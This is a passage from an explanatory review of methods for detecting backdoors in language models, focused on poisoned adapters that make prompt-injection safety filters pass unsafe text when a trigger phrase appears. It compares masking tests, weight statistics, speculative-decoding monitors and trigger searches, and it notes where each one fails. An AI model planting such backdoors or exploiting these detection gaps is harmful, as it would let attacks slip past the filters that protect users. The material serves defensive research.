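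1. The developer runs the clean examples through the model and records the probability it gives to every possible next word where the label belongs. These records serve as reference points.
2. For a new text, the method obtains the same probabilities and measures their distance from each reference point.
3. It hides a randomly chosen word and measures the distances again, noting how much the order of the reference points from nearest to farthest has changed.
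4. It repeats this with other words hidden, and flags the text if the size of the change varies too much.

A simplified calculation shows why a strong backdoor is hard to hide. Suppose a text has n words, one of which is the trigger. If hiding the trigger shifts the measurement by D and hiding any other word has no effect, the standard deviation over all n possibilities is

D × √(n − 1) / n

The attack escapes detection only if this signal stays below the threshold. A more effective backdoor generally has a larger D, so the attacker has to choose between effectiveness and stealth. But the signal also weakens as the text gets longer, from 0.22D at 20 words to 0.07D at 200. Texts in the five test datasets averaged only 10 to 24 words, so detection might work less well on long posts.

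The researchers tested the method on RoBERTa-large with 16 clean examples per class, using five kinds of backdoor on each dataset. The table compares it with three older methods. ONION looks for words that seem out of place, while RAP and STRIP examine how changing the text affects the verdict.

| Texts with the trigger that each method missed | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Masking-differential prompting | 5% | 0% to 11% |
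| ONION | 27% | 4% to 81% |
| RAP | 49% | 19% to 93% |
| STRIP | 81% | 60% to 99% |

The paper says its method missed the fewest texts in every case, but its results show that ONION missed fewer in three of the 25. The paper's method still has a large overall advantage. The older methods did worse partly because they need more data to set their thresholds.

Masking-differential prompting wrongly flagged about 5% of clean texts. If one text in 1,000 contained the trigger, the method would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. Treating every flagged text as unsafe would raise a filter's false positive rate by up to 5 percentage points.

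The results also depended on the kind of prompt. The main tests used trained soft prompts, partly optimised to make clean texts less sensitive to masking. With ordinary written prompts, the method missed up to 38% of texts containing the trigger. The method also uses RoBERTa's built-in symbol for a hidden word. Most current language models lack such a symbol, so a developer using one of them would have to adapt the method. If some of the few examples were poisoned, the reference points could be unreliable. The method therefore complements a careful reading of the examples but can't replace it.

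*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) monitors running chatbots for backdoors with almost no extra computation. Many services have a small model draft the next few words, which a larger model then accepts or rejects. The probability of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, its predictions move away from those of a clean small model, and it usually rejects more of the draft. A long answer provides many of these decisions to average, far more than a filter's one-word verdict. The nearest equivalent for a filter would be to run a second, trusted filter and investigate texts that the two classify differently.

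### Trying a list of phrases

Lelle developed two tests for people who download a finished adapter, and tried them on the poisoned prompt-injection filters described earlier.

The behavioural test puts each of 21 phrases in front of 60 known injections and records how many the filter passes. It then calculates the average pass rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap suggests that one phrase has an unusual effect, while a high average suggests a backdoor that responds to many phrases.

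Lelle set the thresholds just high enough for four clean filters to pass, then tested 30 poisoned ones. Both measures caught all 30 as long as the list contained phrases related to the trigger, even if the exact trigger was missing. Without any related phrases, the gap caught 25 and the average caught 26. The missed filters had all been trained on fewer than 20 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were relatively weak.

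The same thresholds worked on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model, although Lelle tested only one clean filter of each. The test failed on the second trigger, the longer phrase made mostly of common words. When the list contained nothing similar to this phrase, the gap was 2.9 points for a clean filter and 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points for three poisoned ones, even though their backdoors usually worked. The average did somewhat better, clearly catching two of the three.

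Four clean filters are also too few to set a reliable threshold. If a threshold equals the highest of four clean scores, another clean filter trained in the same way has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. This seems to have happened in the experiment with the second trigger, where a clean filter had a gap of 3.1 points on a longer list of phrases, above the threshold of 2.5 for the original list.

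### Inspecting an adapter's weights

Lelle's other test examines the adapter's weights without running the filter. For each of the 196 matrices that the Qwen adapter changes, it multiplies the two trained LoRA matrices together to get the correction. It then calculates the correction's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of the 196 results.

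On Qwen 1.5B, this statistic was higher for all 30 poisoned filters than for any of the four clean ones, though the smallest difference was only about 1%. The table shows how well it worked elsewhere (an AUC of 0.5 is chance).

| Model and LoRA rank | Clean and poisoned filters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 and 30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 and 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 and 3 | 1.00 |
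| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 and 19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 1B, rank 16 | 3 and 3 | 0.56 |

Even where the statistic worked, each rank needed its own threshold. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned filter at rank 8 and flagged every clean filter at rank 32. On Qwen 7B, the adapter's random starting values affected the statistic more than the poison did. The best of 19 weight statistics caught only nine of the 19 poisoned filters without flagging a clean one.

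On Llama, four other statistics, including the average size of the corrections, perfectly separated the clean filters from the poisoned ones. This is weak evidence because Lelle reported ten statistics, and with only three filters of each kind, a meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly in one direction or the other 10% of the time.

It is also unclear what the test detects. On Qwen 1.5B, filters trained with three and five poisoned examples scored above all the clean filters, even though their backdoors didn't work. The test may be detecting contradictory labels in the training data, in which case ordinary labelling mistakes could also trigger it. Lelle's experiments didn't check this.

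Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used far more adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. For each of three model families, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The detector uses 20 numbers from the attention matrices of a single layer. Several describe whether the correction is concentrated in one direction or spread over many, because the researchers expected a simple link from trigger to response to dominate it. The detector classified another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per family without error.

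The detector's success probably depends on the setup. Measures of concentration worked poorly in Lelle's tests, where the adapters changed all 28 layers and the poison affected a classification. In the detector's tests, each adapter changed only one layer, and the researchers' example backdoor makes the model print a fixed word. According to their summary, the test adapters included classification tasks, but the detailed list of clean test adapters contains none. The detector might therefore not recognise a poisoned safety filter.

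The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms. The researchers assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they describe resistance to an attacker who does as an open problem.

### Searching for the trigger

Finding the trigger would be much stronger evidence of tampering than finding unusual weights, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a tester would have to guess the trigger.

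In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test ways of recovering triggers. Some were safety classifiers that labeled harmful requests safe when the trigger was present. The tester could inspect the weights and knew what the attacker wanted the model to do, but had no training data and no clean version of the model.

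The simplest method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, which a real tester wouldn't know to do. Trying every pair of candidates would mean testing about 576 million phrases. Single words might still uncover some longer triggers, since one rare word was enough to activate Lelle's first backdoor on Qwen.

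Methods that use the model's gradients to search for harmful phrases found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. In a post about the project, Hughes and colleagues reported that a method based on curvature found 42% of the triggers, compared with none for two gradient-based searches. This method measures how sharply a candidate word changes the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing requests. The 42% figure is for chatbots, and a safety classifier may not have comparable weights for refusal.

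Many unrelated words also made the poisoned chatbots misbehave, and on one Qwen model the real trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. These other words make the trigger harder to identify, but they make it easier to notice that something is wrong. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating unusually broad vulnerability as a warning sign, much as Lelle's test does with the average pass rate.

They also argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because many harmless phrases also change a model's behaviour. This is less of a problem for the owner of a safety filter, who can test for an attacker's two obvious aims: getting unsafe texts passed and getting harmless texts on a particular subject flagged.

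### How much clean data the tests need

Most of these tests need more clean material than a small filter comes with:

| Check | What it needs | Can the owner of 40 clean examples use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every example | Time and the original examples | Yes |
| Masking-differential prompting | 16 clean examples per class in the main tests | Yes |
| Lelle's phrase test | 60 unsafe texts and several clean filters | Only with outside data |
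| Lelle's weight test | Clean adapters with the same model and rank | Only with comparable training data |
| Weight screening with 20 numbers | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model family | No |
| Trying 24,000 words | About 150 unsafe texts | Only with outside data |

The owner could train a few clean adapters on their own 40 examples, but these would be a poor standard for judging a downloaded adapter's weights, which might differ simply because its creator used more data.

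Unsafe test texts are easier to obtain, because the owner can take them from a public collection, as long as the filter flags them when no trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues found that a trigger that made a model classify code as safe also worked on other kinds of text, so the test texts may not have to match the filter's policy exactly.

A strong backdoor also takes far fewer than 150 texts to detect once the right word is on the list. Suppose the owner tests each of 24,000 words on ten unsafe texts, and the filter misses each text 10% of the time when the added word is harmless. The chance that it misses at least eight of the ten is about 0.00004%, so the owner should expect about 0.01 false alarms across the whole list. Real errors aren't independent, since some texts are easier to miss than others, but the owner can reduce this problem by choosing texts that the filter flags confidently.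 With ten texts per word, the search takes 240,000 runs of the filter instead of 3.6 million.
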